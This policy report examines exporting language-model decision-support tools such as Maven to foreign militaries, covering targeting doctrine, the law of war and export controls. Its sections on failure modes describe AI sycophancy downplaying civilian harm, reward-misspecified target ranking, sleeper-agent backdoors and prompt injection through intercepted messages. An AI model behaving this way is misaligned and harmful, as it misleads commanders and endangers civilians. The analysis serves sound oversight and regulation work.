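# Exporting language models and other AI decision-support tools to foreign militaries: accountability, human control and the law of war

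## What the tools do and how they reach foreign militaries

A military decision-support tool is software that analyses information or recommends actions to military staff but does not itself apply force. The US Air Force has used a simple version for decades to compile its daily flying orders. Newer tools contain artificial intelligence, and many contain a large language model (a language model, for short), a general-purpose AI system that reads and writes text. A headquarters can use a tool with a language model to summarise intelligence, draft plans and rank possible targets.

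Companies now sell such tools abroad. In each sale, the supplier is the company that provides the tool or the model inside it, the recipient is the foreign armed force that will use it, and the exporting state is the state whose law governs the transfer. Before considering any legal question, whoever approves or refuses the sale needs to know how headquarters staff would use the software.

### How the software works

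*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines a decision-support tool by six functions. The software collects data of every kind in one organised store, generates information suited to each user's job, and lets users build their own displays and reports. It also shares the store with other authorised users, connects directly to older military systems so nobody has to retype data, and automates some of the steps that follow a decision. This automation involves the software more directly in fighting than the word "support" suggests. In the US Army, the Maven Smart System passes the target data and the order to fire to the artillery once a person has given approval.

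Maven is the best-known American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Users see these sources on one map. Computer-vision models, which find objects in images, search live drone and satellite footage and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program.

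This saves much labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls analysts spending 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing them. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is good evidence about staffing but weak evidence about accuracy, because it compares exercises with a war and CSIS gives no rate of wrong targets for either.

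Computer vision does narrow tasks, such as locating vehicles in an image. A language model lets an analyst ask in ordinary words what the vehicles seem to be doing and how the force might respond. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop plans and look for patterns over time across thousands of computer-vision detections. In Manson's book, an unnamed official of the same agency credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence for the fivefold figure, though it is plausible that language models speed up targeting.

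A language model's training data does not include new information such as last night's patrol reports, so other software has to supply it. Usually, an analyst types a question, a connecting layer finds relevant stored documents and records, and the model writes its answer from them. Maven's connecting layer is Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. It includes a tool for working on uploaded documents, another for building assistants with access to a unit's own information and software, and a third that lets users create new language-model functions without writing code.

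Sensor data reach the model by a similar route. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, drone detections went into Maven and then to an assistant, which wrote recommendations about next steps. An assistant in such a chain may have only the detection record (a label, a place and a time), not the image. If the vision model has labelled a farm lorry as a missile launcher, the assistant can repeat the mistake in fluent prose. CSIS drew much of its account from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, which are a fair guide to what functions exist but give little indication of how often they go wrong.

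### One request through a headquarters

Suppose a commander asks whether an enemy division could cross a certain river within three days, and how to stop it. An intelligence analyst takes the question first and puts it to an AI tool. The tool searches patrol reports, intercepted messages and satellite detections, and drafts a summary: bridging equipment has arrived in two villages near the river. The analyst checks the draft against the reports behind it, removes a claim that rests on a single old sighting, and sends the rest up the chain of command.

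Planning comes next, following the order set out in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026). Staff analyse the mission and develop courses of action, the alternative plans they will put to the commander. They test the plans, partly by wargaming, then compare them and their risks, and the commander chooses one. A language model can write the first drafts of these plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for staff to consider. For the river, such a tool might offer three: move a brigade up to the near bank, jam the division's communications, or destroy the bridging equipment. The commander chooses to destroy the equipment.

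The request now enters the targeting process, which NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides into six phases. In the first, the commander sets objectives and guidance, which must stay within the target categories that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, has approved. In the second, target development, staff identify, locate and describe each possible target and propose it for attack. The proposal is called a target nomination until someone approves it.

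At this stage, software can match the trucks in the villages to known bridging equipment, fill in the target file and rank the trucks against everything else on the list. In recent American air operations, staff have done most of this work in spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how hard it is to keep the versions at different commands consistent. An out-of-date version can lead to an attack on civilians or friendly troops. Replacing the spreadsheets with one shared record would remove some of those errors. This is a safety argument for the tools that critics tend to overlook.

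People then decide whether the target is valid, through a Target Validation Board chaired by the commander or a delegate and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board checks that the target serves the commander's aims, that the sources behind it are credible and that the law permits an attack. The most relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, which governs how the parties conduct an armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only the combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target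 and to avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm to be excessive.

If a target passes, specialists work out which weapon or other means would suit it and estimate the likely civilian casualties and damage. Computer models help with the estimate. NATO states that the estimate is meant to aid the commander's judgement, not replace it. The commander then approves or refuses the target. In the river case, the commander might approve striking the equipment in one village but not in the other, where the trucks stand beside a clinic. The approved list is a formal order to subordinate forces, and a tool can format and send the messages needed to carry it out.

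The last step in the round is assessment. The tool can compare images from before and after the strike, and staff judge whether the division can still cross, whether the strike hurt civilians and whether to attack again. Under the doctrine, assessment includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties, and staff must keep formal records of decisions and advice, especially from target development and the commander's decision.

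The notional American cycle for planning air attacks lasts 72 hours, with about 24 for target development. NATO has a quicker process, dynamic targeting, for targets identified too late to be included in planned attacks. Staff finish developing, validating and prioritising these targets within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. Because this leaves less time for each check, fast tools are most attractive in dynamic targeting, but their wrong recommendations are probably also hardest to catch there.

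Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people are responsible for selecting and authorising targets, according to heise online's *Palantir*. That correctly describes formal authority in the river case, where a person signed off at every stage. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objects that these systems structure the choice before a person arrives at it. In the river case, the software drafted all three plans the commander chose from, and the board examined the trucks because a ranking had put them near the top. Both descriptions are accurate, and how much a decision to sell can rely on human approval depends on how much the people signing are able to check.

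### NATO's purchase of Maven

On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys information systems for the alliance, finalised the purchase of a version called Maven Smart System NATO. The user is Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Mons, Belgium. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists the system's purposes as bringing intelligence together, targeting, awareness of the battlefield, planning and faster decisions, and names language models among its applications. Not every sale will include targeting in its stated purpose from the start, as this one did.

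The purchase took six months from outlining the requirement, among the quickest in NATO's history. It helped that there was no competition. In *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, Rozouvan reported for the defence publisher Janes that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir alone, and that a SHAPE representative described Maven as already active in nine NATO countries. The price is not public. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* describes officers using it to look up the supply state of a friendly unit, targeting data on a possible adversary, or social-media reports of local unrest. They can cross-check these in minutes, which took hours or days when they had to go through separate databases.

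Bringing the system fully into service took longer than buying it. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises from Stavanger in Norway, was training selected staff to use it. Janes quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying that SHAPE and the joint headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the software. He added, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO's security board cleared it to run on the classified network for both exercises and real missions.

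By then the product differed from the one NATO had bought. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* cites the programme's director, US Army Colonel Arnel David, as saying that more than 50 applications were added to the system during 2025. An official who approved the March 2025 version would not have approved the version in use a year later.

In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David said that the software has more than 10,000 users and that NATO runs it on its own servers and controls every update. His colleague Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke said that if a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can tag the file so that it never appears in the targeting part of the system. Staff no longer have to remember the condition, but someone still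 has to apply the right tag.

Evidence about the American Maven applies only partly to NATO's version. According to DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*, NATO warned against confusing its purchase with the US geospatial agency's Maven programme, although that programme also includes Palantir's technology. The American system has run on Anthropic's Claude, while the Joint Warfare Centre lists models from France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta for NATO's version, so the two systems can give different answers to the same question.

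### Britain's agreement with Palantir

The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, dated 18 September 2025, announced that Palantir and the armed forces would develop software for data analysis, intelligence, decision support and targeting. Some of it would combine information from many sources to give commanders "faster options for attacking an enemy target". Ministers' reasons for the deal included speed, jobs and investment. The £1.5 billion cited in press reports is the amount Palantir may invest in Britain. The government put the possible defence work at up to £750 million over five years.

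The contract that followed is smaller, at £240.6 million. The UK Ministry of Defence awarded it without competition, to run from April 2026 to March 2029, according to the public notice *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). It covers software for decisions from strategy down to live operations, and the software must work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. The notice describes it as a follow-on agreement, so the ministry was already a customer. The seller is Palantir's British subsidiary, so on paper the deal is between two British bodies, although the technology belongs to an American group. The performance measures in the notice include platform availability, support, programme requirements and social value. They do not include the accuracy of the software's output, though the full contract may deal with it.

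### Why states share the tools

The main reason governments give is that they expect to fight together. *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists problems in earlier coalitions: networks that did not connect, conflicting classification rules, national restrictions that staff tracked in "enormous spreadsheets", and language barriers that contributed to near-fatal incidents. The paper examines four uses for decision-support tools: giving all partners one picture of the battlefield, supporting coalition targeting, translating, and speeding up foreign disclosure, the process of deciding what intelligence may go to which partner.

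Disclosure is perhaps the easiest of these to justify. Staff have to check material against release rules before it can go to a foreign partner, and the process is notoriously slow. The American Maven has a portal that tracks those rules, using a policy library that runs on a language model, and sends releasable material to partner networks. In The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, the NATO official Marco Criscuolo gives a sense of the scale of the wider problem. He counts five domains of operation, three levels of command and five levels of classification, which makes 75 combinations without counting the nations involved.

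Militaries also want these tools for their speed, and more so since the United States used Maven to help strike over 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 war with Iran. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. A single validation board working around the clock would have less than 30 seconds to review each target.

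CSET sees reason to hope that the tools will benefit coalitions, and it relies on Maven as its example throughout. It thinks the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic: limits on sharing information, differing technical and security standards, and distrust of partners and of the technology. Allied governments also face a backlash at home over deals with American vendors, and the US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic has added to their doubts about depending on those vendors. Several now say publicly that they want "sovereign AI", meaning systems under their own control.

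Allies also interpret the law of war differently, which complicates any shared targeting tool. Under NATO doctrine, if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, staff presume that it is not. The United States formally reserved on this point, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption. A tool that flags doubtful buildings would therefore need different settings for an American user and for an ally that follows the NATO doctrine as written.

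The coalition argument is strongest inside NATO, where forces already share doctrine and networks. NATO Maven received its security accreditation in a year, with initial approval after six months, while accreditation on American networks can take 18 months. CSET considers the alliance uniquely well placed to adopt such tools. A common picture and quicker disclosure matter much less for a recipient that will seldom fight beside the exporting state, so the export has to be justified by what the tool does for the recipient alone.

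### The example sale

NATO is an unusual customer because it has its own data centres, its own accreditation board and oversight from 32 governments. A smaller sale is closer to what many suppliers and licensing officials would face. The example sale described next is invented, including its companies, states and products.

A company sells an assistant that contains a language model to the military headquarters of a partner state. The assistant runs on the recipient's own servers, so the recipient holds a copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The assistant serves 12 analysts a shift, summarising their reports and drafting courses of action. The sale documents list these tasks as the end use, meaning what the recipient will actually do with the tool. In the river case, the assistant would have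 written the intelligence summary and the three plans, and its work would have ended when the commander chose a plan.

Later the supplier delivers an update that lets the assistant rank targets. The servers and analysts are the same, but the assistant is now also used in target development, before targets go to the validation board. Analysts who used to ask it what the overnight reports contained can now ask it which trucks to nominate first.

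## Deciding what is being sold: how a language model differs from a weapon

In the example sale, the assistant at first summarises reports and drafts plans, but by the end it can also rank targets. The supplier could truthfully call both versions "non-lethal", because neither fires anything, so a licensing official learns very little from the label. The official's first task is to describe the item by what its users can make it do.

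*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a test. It calls for extra oversight of any military system that meets two conditions. The system must depend on AI methods that bring their own risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings. At least one of its AI functions must also contribute, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises. The assistant clearly meets the first condition. It arguably met the second before the update, since one of its three plans for the river was to destroy the bridging equipment.

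This test catches tools that would escape scrutiny under the label "non-lethal". But it doesn't distinguish between the two versions of the assistant, which an official needs to do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list Project Maven as an autonomous weapon, in the same table as exploding drones, which is a broader use of "weapon" than most legal definitions allow.

A fuller description would set out what the model can write on request, what data it reads, who can change it and which other systems receive its output. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), 2025) recommends looking at similar features, including any connection to a weapon and who may authorise what. In the example sale, the description should list target rankings from the first day, because an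 analyst could paste a list of trucks into the original version and ask which to strike first. A general-purpose model would probably answer unless the supplier had trained it to refuse. The update makes this ranking quicker and builds it into the recipient's targeting work.

### A product with no fixed function

An examiner can usually say what a weapon is for. This is true even of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead and is far more autonomous than anything in the example sale. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The drone circles an area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off. People assembled the library and set how close a match must be, so an examiner can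 inspect both and test the drone against real radars. Users cannot give the Harpy unrelated tasks, such as summarising a report, as they can a language model.

A language model has no such library. Users set its task in ordinary words, and the same weights can produce a fuel schedule or an attack plan. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American startup that adapted a general-purpose model from Meta, reportedly using military doctrine and texts on IHL, and advertised it as a chatbot that could help choose the munition for destroying a target.

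Some weapons can change roles too. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator orders each launch, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages targets by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that settings and orders, as well as design, can determine whether a weapon is autonomous, meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. But an examiner can test each of the Patriot's few modes, while nobody can write out a list of modes to test for a language model.

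The model's behaviour can also change after delivery. An update may replace the weights, and earlier test results then no longer apply. Most products also include standing instructions that the model receives before each question, and adding one line to them can alter thousands of answers. The wording of a question also affects the answer.

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that one check before deployment is not enough, because machine-learning models change and adapt in use. That description does not quite fit most language models, whose weights stay the same until someone replaces them. But the war often changes around the model. The enemy adopts new vehicles or slang, and answers that were right can become wrong within months. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that operators may be unable to detect this kind of decline in a model that advises commanders.

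Sometimes a tool's use changes without any change to the tool itself. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and give the example of Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool as its operators experimented with it. The example sale is similar, except that the supplier's update leaves a delivery record. When operators discover a new use by themselves, the exporting state has no such record to alert it to the change.

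### Wrong answers and missing options

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support tool causes no harm until a person believes it and acts. Blanchard and Bruun describe the weapon's risk as direct and the tool's as indirect. The tool's safety therefore depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

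Language models make this harder because their errors are as well written as their correct answers. Companies train them to produce likely, well-formed text, so a model may fill a gap in its information with a plausible sentence, where a spreadsheet would show an empty cell. For example, the startup chose a sample of its munitions chatbot's advice on airstrikes for an advertisement, and The Intercept called that advice "worthless" in its headline about the advertisement. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias.

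Language models sometimes err towards what the user hopes to read, a tendency called sycophancy. The 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) lists it among technical failures and gives the example of a tool that plays down an estimate of civilian harm because an accurate one would complicate the mission. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's answers and often prefer agreeable ones. A commander who writes "confirm that we can destroy the bridging equipment safely" may get a more reassuring answer than one who asks what could go wrong.

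A missing option is harder to catch than a false sentence, which an analyst can compare with the reports behind it. If the assistant's three plans for the river left out a fourth, such as blocking the approach road, nothing on the page would show the gap, however carefully the commander chose among the three. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such distortion can arise without any fault in the software. These tools exist to filter a mass of information, and the commander will not see whatever their designers treat as noise.

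Better presentation solves part of this problem. Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023) records an expert panel in The Hague. In it, Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO says that users can be more critical when a tool gives the pros and cons of several actions than when it gives only its top choice. But this doesn't help users consider options the tool leaves out.

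A ranking can mislead even when every entry in it is accurate. IAPS describes developers who accidentally reward the wrong thing in training, so the tool learns to rank easy-to-confirm targets of little value above important ones. A validation board that checks each target separately would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the order. In another of the memo's examples, a tool rewarded for following existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy whose irregular tactics that doctrine does not cover.

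A language model's errors also spread in a way that a single analyst's do not. Twelve people working separately will make different mistakes and may catch each other's, but if they all use the same model, they will share many of its mistakes. If it misreads the nickname of an enemy engineering unit, it will probably do so for all of them until somebody notices. The same error can then appear in a summary, in the plan based on that summary and in the target file that cites both. An officer who reads all three may take the repetition for confirmation. A consistent bias towards escalation, which researchers have found in simulated nuclear crises, would spread through a headquarters in the same way.

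### Civilian data and tampering

Arms manufacturers can usually trace a weapon's parts. Developers of commercial language models train them on vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and employ many people to rate their answers. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) examines what happens when armed forces adopt such models.

Khlaaf and colleagues are also concerned about privacy. Training data often include personal information about civilians, some of it from data brokers. Attackers can sometimes recover this data by studying a model's answers, even without access to its weights, and the researchers found no reliable way to prevent this. They therefore see commercial models as a link between data that companies collect for advertising and the target lists of armed forces. They also note that a 2024 US executive order restricted the transfer of Americans' bulk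 personal data to certain countries but did not cover models trained on such data.

It is uncertain how much this adds to the danger of a particular sale. Researchers have extracted training data from models, but Khlaaf and colleagues give no case of a military finding a target that way. Their main warning is based on Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel has used in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model. Where's Daddy, for instance, reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. In the example sale, the records that the recipient loads into the assistant probably endanger local civilians more than any training data it retains.

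Tampering is a more general problem because it can happen at many points. Someone who controls web pages that a developer is likely to collect can plant misleading text in the training data. A hired rater can score answers dishonestly to push the model in a chosen direction. Attackers can also produce a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. IAPS gives the example of a tool that starts targeting allied forces once triggered. Ordinary tests may miss this because the testers do not know the trigger, and research suggests that such behaviour can survive deliberate attempts to expose it.

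After delivery, an enemy can manipulate the model's inputs instead. Spoofed sensor data could fool many military systems, but an enemy can also attack a language model through text. In the river case, the model receives both the intercepted messages and its user's instructions as text. An enemy who expects interception could therefore broadcast a sentence written to change the model's summary.

Engineers of safety-critical systems normally guard against tampering by keeping a documented history of everything that went into the product, a practice called traceability. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models lack such a history because the sources of their data and labour are partly unknown. They ask whether states should build separate models for military use, but concede that these would still make errors and could still leak data through their answers. They also quote the US Navy's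 chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who described commercial models as "not recommended for operational use cases". American forces have used them anyway, including Anthropic's Claude in Maven. A smaller recipient is even less likely to build its own model, so in practice it may have to choose between a commercial model and none.

IAPS says that the technical failures it describes have occurred in experiments and could plausibly affect military tools. That is a good reason to test for them before a sale, but it isn't evidence of how often a headquarters would encounter them.

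### Rules written for weapons

The main American policy on military autonomy, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, does not deal with these problems. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), its definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Software that drafts a plan or ranks trucks does not engage targets, and IAPS concludes that the directive does not cover it.

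IAPS wants the Pentagon to change this by making a specific person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target, and by requiring people to review every AI-generated target at each stage. This would be an improvement for American forces, but a Pentagon directive does not bind a foreign headquarters. The recipient in the example sale would have to follow such rules only if its own government or the contract required it.

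International negotiators have also concentrated on weapons. On 4 September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target and cause loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On 21 November governments meeting in Geneva agreed to develop rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

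People intervene at every stage of the river case, so the assistant appears to fall outside the experts' description. Sari sees a possible exception in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would exclude, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final wording requires only that weapons and components operate together. The group's chair said that the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it. Read literally, the description might include analytical software just because it can send data to an autonomous weapon. It could then cover the updated assistant if the recipient sent the assistant's ranked list to drones that attack without further approval. The original version is much harder to fit into the description.

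Blanchard and Bruun consider three ways to fill the gap: adding decision-support tools to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a dedicated process, or leaving the tools to wider discussions of military AI. The weapons talks have built up a decade of expertise. However, participants have mostly avoided distinguishing AI from older technology, and some definitions of an autonomous weapon even include landmines, so problems specific to AI could be overlooked. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process, but an official who has to decide on a sale this year cannot wait for any of the three.

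### How far the case for the tools holds

Supporters of these tools argue that a person still makes the decision, that military staff have always used software, and that better information can protect civilians. Each argument has some truth, but how much depends on the task.

A state that would sell a foreign military an ordinary supply-management program has little reason to refuse to sell a logistics assistant merely because it contains a language model, provided that the recipient really uses it for supplies. Older software has done similar work for years. If the assistant schedules fuel deliveries badly, a driver finds an empty depot and someone corrects the schedule. The error can be serious, and in battle it can kill soldiers, but people usually notice it, and it does not select anyone for attack.

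Planning is less clear, because the commander chooses the plan from options that the assistant has written. Blanchard and Bruun agree that decision-support software is not new, but many older programs followed rules that people had written and could inspect. Calculating how long a brigade needs to reach a river is also a much narrower job than proposing to send it there.

But human planners leave out options too. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales Nederland told the panel in The Hague that people have biases of their own, so a model should be compared with real staff, who may be tired and short of time. A model can give them more options, including less destructive ones such as jamming the division's communications. Wargaming the plans also gives staff a chance to find mistakes. If they have enough time to do that, the case for a planning tool is reasonable.

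Human approval can lose most of its value in target nomination. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when operators passively approve recommendations, a decision-support tool becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. They cite Gospel, a system that encourages people to move quickly from recommendation to attack, although they reportedly still authorise each strike. A validation board with only seconds for each target could do little more than approve the list.

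The humanitarian argument is both strongest and most disputed here. IAPS is critical of these tools but gives an example of how one could help. A target is about to move, and an analyst asks for new strike options using only the aircraft already in the area. The tool reports that the available munition has a larger blast radius and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer can then weigh the added risk against the chance that the target escapes. Without the tool, they might have relied on an estimate for a different weapon.

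Assaad and Dorsey counter such hopes with reports from Gaza that tools designed to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because the tools were inaccurate. Assaad and Dorsey blame the military's use of the systems more than their design, and they think AI could improve humanitarian outcomes under proper constraints. In the IAPS example, staff use the tool to examine one target more closely, whereas the Gaza reports describe tools that produced many more targets. An official who hears the humanitarian argument should find out which use the recipient intends.

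### Grading the functions of the example sale

The official should grade each function separately, because the arguments hold for some functions and fail for others. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish tools that describe a situation, predict what may happen or recommend an action. Pavlin adds that people can still catch errors when a tool describes something, such as an object in a satellite image, but have much less chance to do so when it selects actions. The scale below combines these points with the stage of the work and any link to a weapon. The checks are those in the river case.

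| Grade | Function | Output | Checks between the output and a strike | In the example sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistics | A fuel schedule | Not applicable: the output proposes no attack | Not a listed use, but possible |
| 2 | Summarising reports | "Bridging equipment has arrived in two villages" | Analyst, planning staff, commander's choice of plan, target staff, validation board, commander's approval of the target | From the start |
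| 3 | Drafting courses of action | "Destroy the bridging equipment" | Planning staff, commander's choice of plan, target staff, validation board, commander's approval of the target | From the start |
| 4 | Ranking targets | A list of trucks in order of priority | Target staff, validation board, commander's approval of the target | After the update |
| 5 | Sending targets directly to a weapon | Coordinates for a drone | One operator, or nobody | No |

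The update moves the assistant from grade 3 to grade 4. The number of checks between its most dangerous output and a strike falls from five to three.

Those three checks may also be weaker than before. Target staff used to do their own work after the assistant had finished, and they might have noticed that some of the trucks were farm lorries. Now the same model writes the summary, drafts the plan and ranks the trucks. If the validation board sees the sources behind a target only through the assistant's summary, it is using the model's own account of the evidence to check the model's work. The official should therefore find out whether the board will see the original reports and images.

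A function with a low grade can still cause harm. A false sighting in a grade 2 summary can get past all six checks if every later reader relies on the summary. Functions close to a strike also differ in how hard they are to justify. Suppose the supplier offered a feature that searched each target file for nearby clinics and schools. It would operate at the same stage as the ranking, but it would prompt staff to recheck a target rather than propose one. Its dangerous error would be a missed clinic, because the board might take the lack of a warning as reassurance. Its testing would need to be as strict as the ranking function's, but an exporting state could approve it more readily.

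The grade also depends on how easily users can go beyond the stated end use. The original assistant is nominally a grade 3 product, but an analyst with a list of trucks can use it for grade 4 work, though more slowly and without the supplier's help. If the exporting state would refuse this recipient a grade 4 tool, it should also hesitate over the grade 3 one, because the recipient will have the weights on its own servers. If it approves only the grade 3 uses, it should treat the later update as a new export that needs its own decision, even if the supplier calls it routine maintenance.

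## Finding out whether the export needs a licence

An official who has graded the assistant's functions knows roughly how much harm the sale could do, but not whether the supplier needs a licence. In most exporting states, the supplier needs one only if the item is on a control list or if a rule about its end use or end user applies. Officials apply legal criteria, such as those in the Arms Trade Treaty, when they assess a licence application, so they don't check a sale against those criteria if it needs no licence.

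Most control lists follow those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 states that maintains one list of munitions and another of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, who wrote a guide to how such controls apply to AI, finds the standards open to interpretation and many governments unsure how to apply them. A supplier normally checks the munitions list, then the dual-use list, then the "catch-all" rules, which cover unlisted items with certain end uses. The item may still be exempt if it is publicly available.

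### What counts as military software

The munitions list covers software under ML21 and technology under ML22. Wassenaar defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". The assistant's running program is software, but its weights and training data are harder to place. Technology includes technical data such as models, formulae and tables, and Brockmann thinks this could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained models. It also includes technical assistance, so a supplier's engineer who helps the recipient set up a listed system may be exporting technology without sending any files.

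ML21's general test is whether software is "specially designed or modified" for another item on the list, for example to make or operate it. Software can meet this test by giving the listed item a specific function. Suppose the recipient's artillery has a fire-control computer, which is listed equipment. A program that converts target files into that computer's format would probably meet the test. A general-purpose language model usually would not, because its developer trained it to handle text for any customer and would have trained it the same way if the artillery did not exist.

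ML21 also names some kinds of software directly, including software specially designed for military use in command, communications, control and intelligence, and software specially designed for simulating military operations. These entries probably matter more for decision-support tools than the general test does, because a headquarters can use a tool that isn't connected to any listed equipment. But an ordinary AI office assistant does not become "specially designed" for military use just because an army buys it.

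ML22 applies only to "required" technology, meaning the technology that allows a listed item to reach its controlled performance or perform its controlled functions. Basic machine-learning algorithms mostly fail this test, even when the list covers the finished model, because they have so many other applications.

Many products fall between a basic algorithm and a dedicated military system. For these, Brockmann suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development: the goal the developer set, the training data, the categories the model learned to use and the final training of the weights. Raw satellite images reveal little about purpose, but it becomes much clearer once staff have selected thousands of them and labelled the vehicles "bridging equipment" or "missile launcher". Many arms producers label their own data or commission a dataset, which makes their models easier to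 classify than one trained on general text.

Meta's general-purpose model would meet neither test, but the munitions chatbot that an American startup built by adapting it might well count as software specially designed for military use.

This method is less helpful when a supplier does not change the model's weights. A commercial model can rank targets without further training if it has a page of standing instructions and a connection to the target database. It is sensible to classify the whole product, because the supplier wrote the instructions, templates and connections for a military headquarters, even if the model's developer had no military purpose.

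Brockmann acknowledges that off-the-shelf models can end up in sensitive military systems, but argues that governments could not control every transfer of them without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Governments also differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed or modified", so the same assistant could need a licence in one exporting state but not in another.

### Dual-use items and end-use rules

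The dual-use list describes items by technical parameters and has sub-entries for related software and technology. Wassenaar has no entry for language models as such. A supplier should still check the rest of its product, because the list covers some encryption, and a military customer will probably want its reports encrypted.

If neither list covers the tool, a catch-all rule may still apply. Brockmann describes a common standard under which these rules cover unlisted items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. National rules on military end use differ from this standard and from one another.

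The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation counts embargoes by the EU, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the UN. Its definition of military end use is narrow, mainly covering building an item into listed military equipment or using it to produce, test or maintain such equipment. A headquarters assistant that only summarises reports might fall outside this definition, even in an embargoed country. Member states can add their own controls on grounds of public security or human rights.

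Britain used much the same definition until 2022, when it widened the rule to cover most unlisted items meant for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed destination. The wider rule applies only when the government tells the exporter that it does. A British supplier could therefore need a licence for the summarising assistant when an EU supplier might not.

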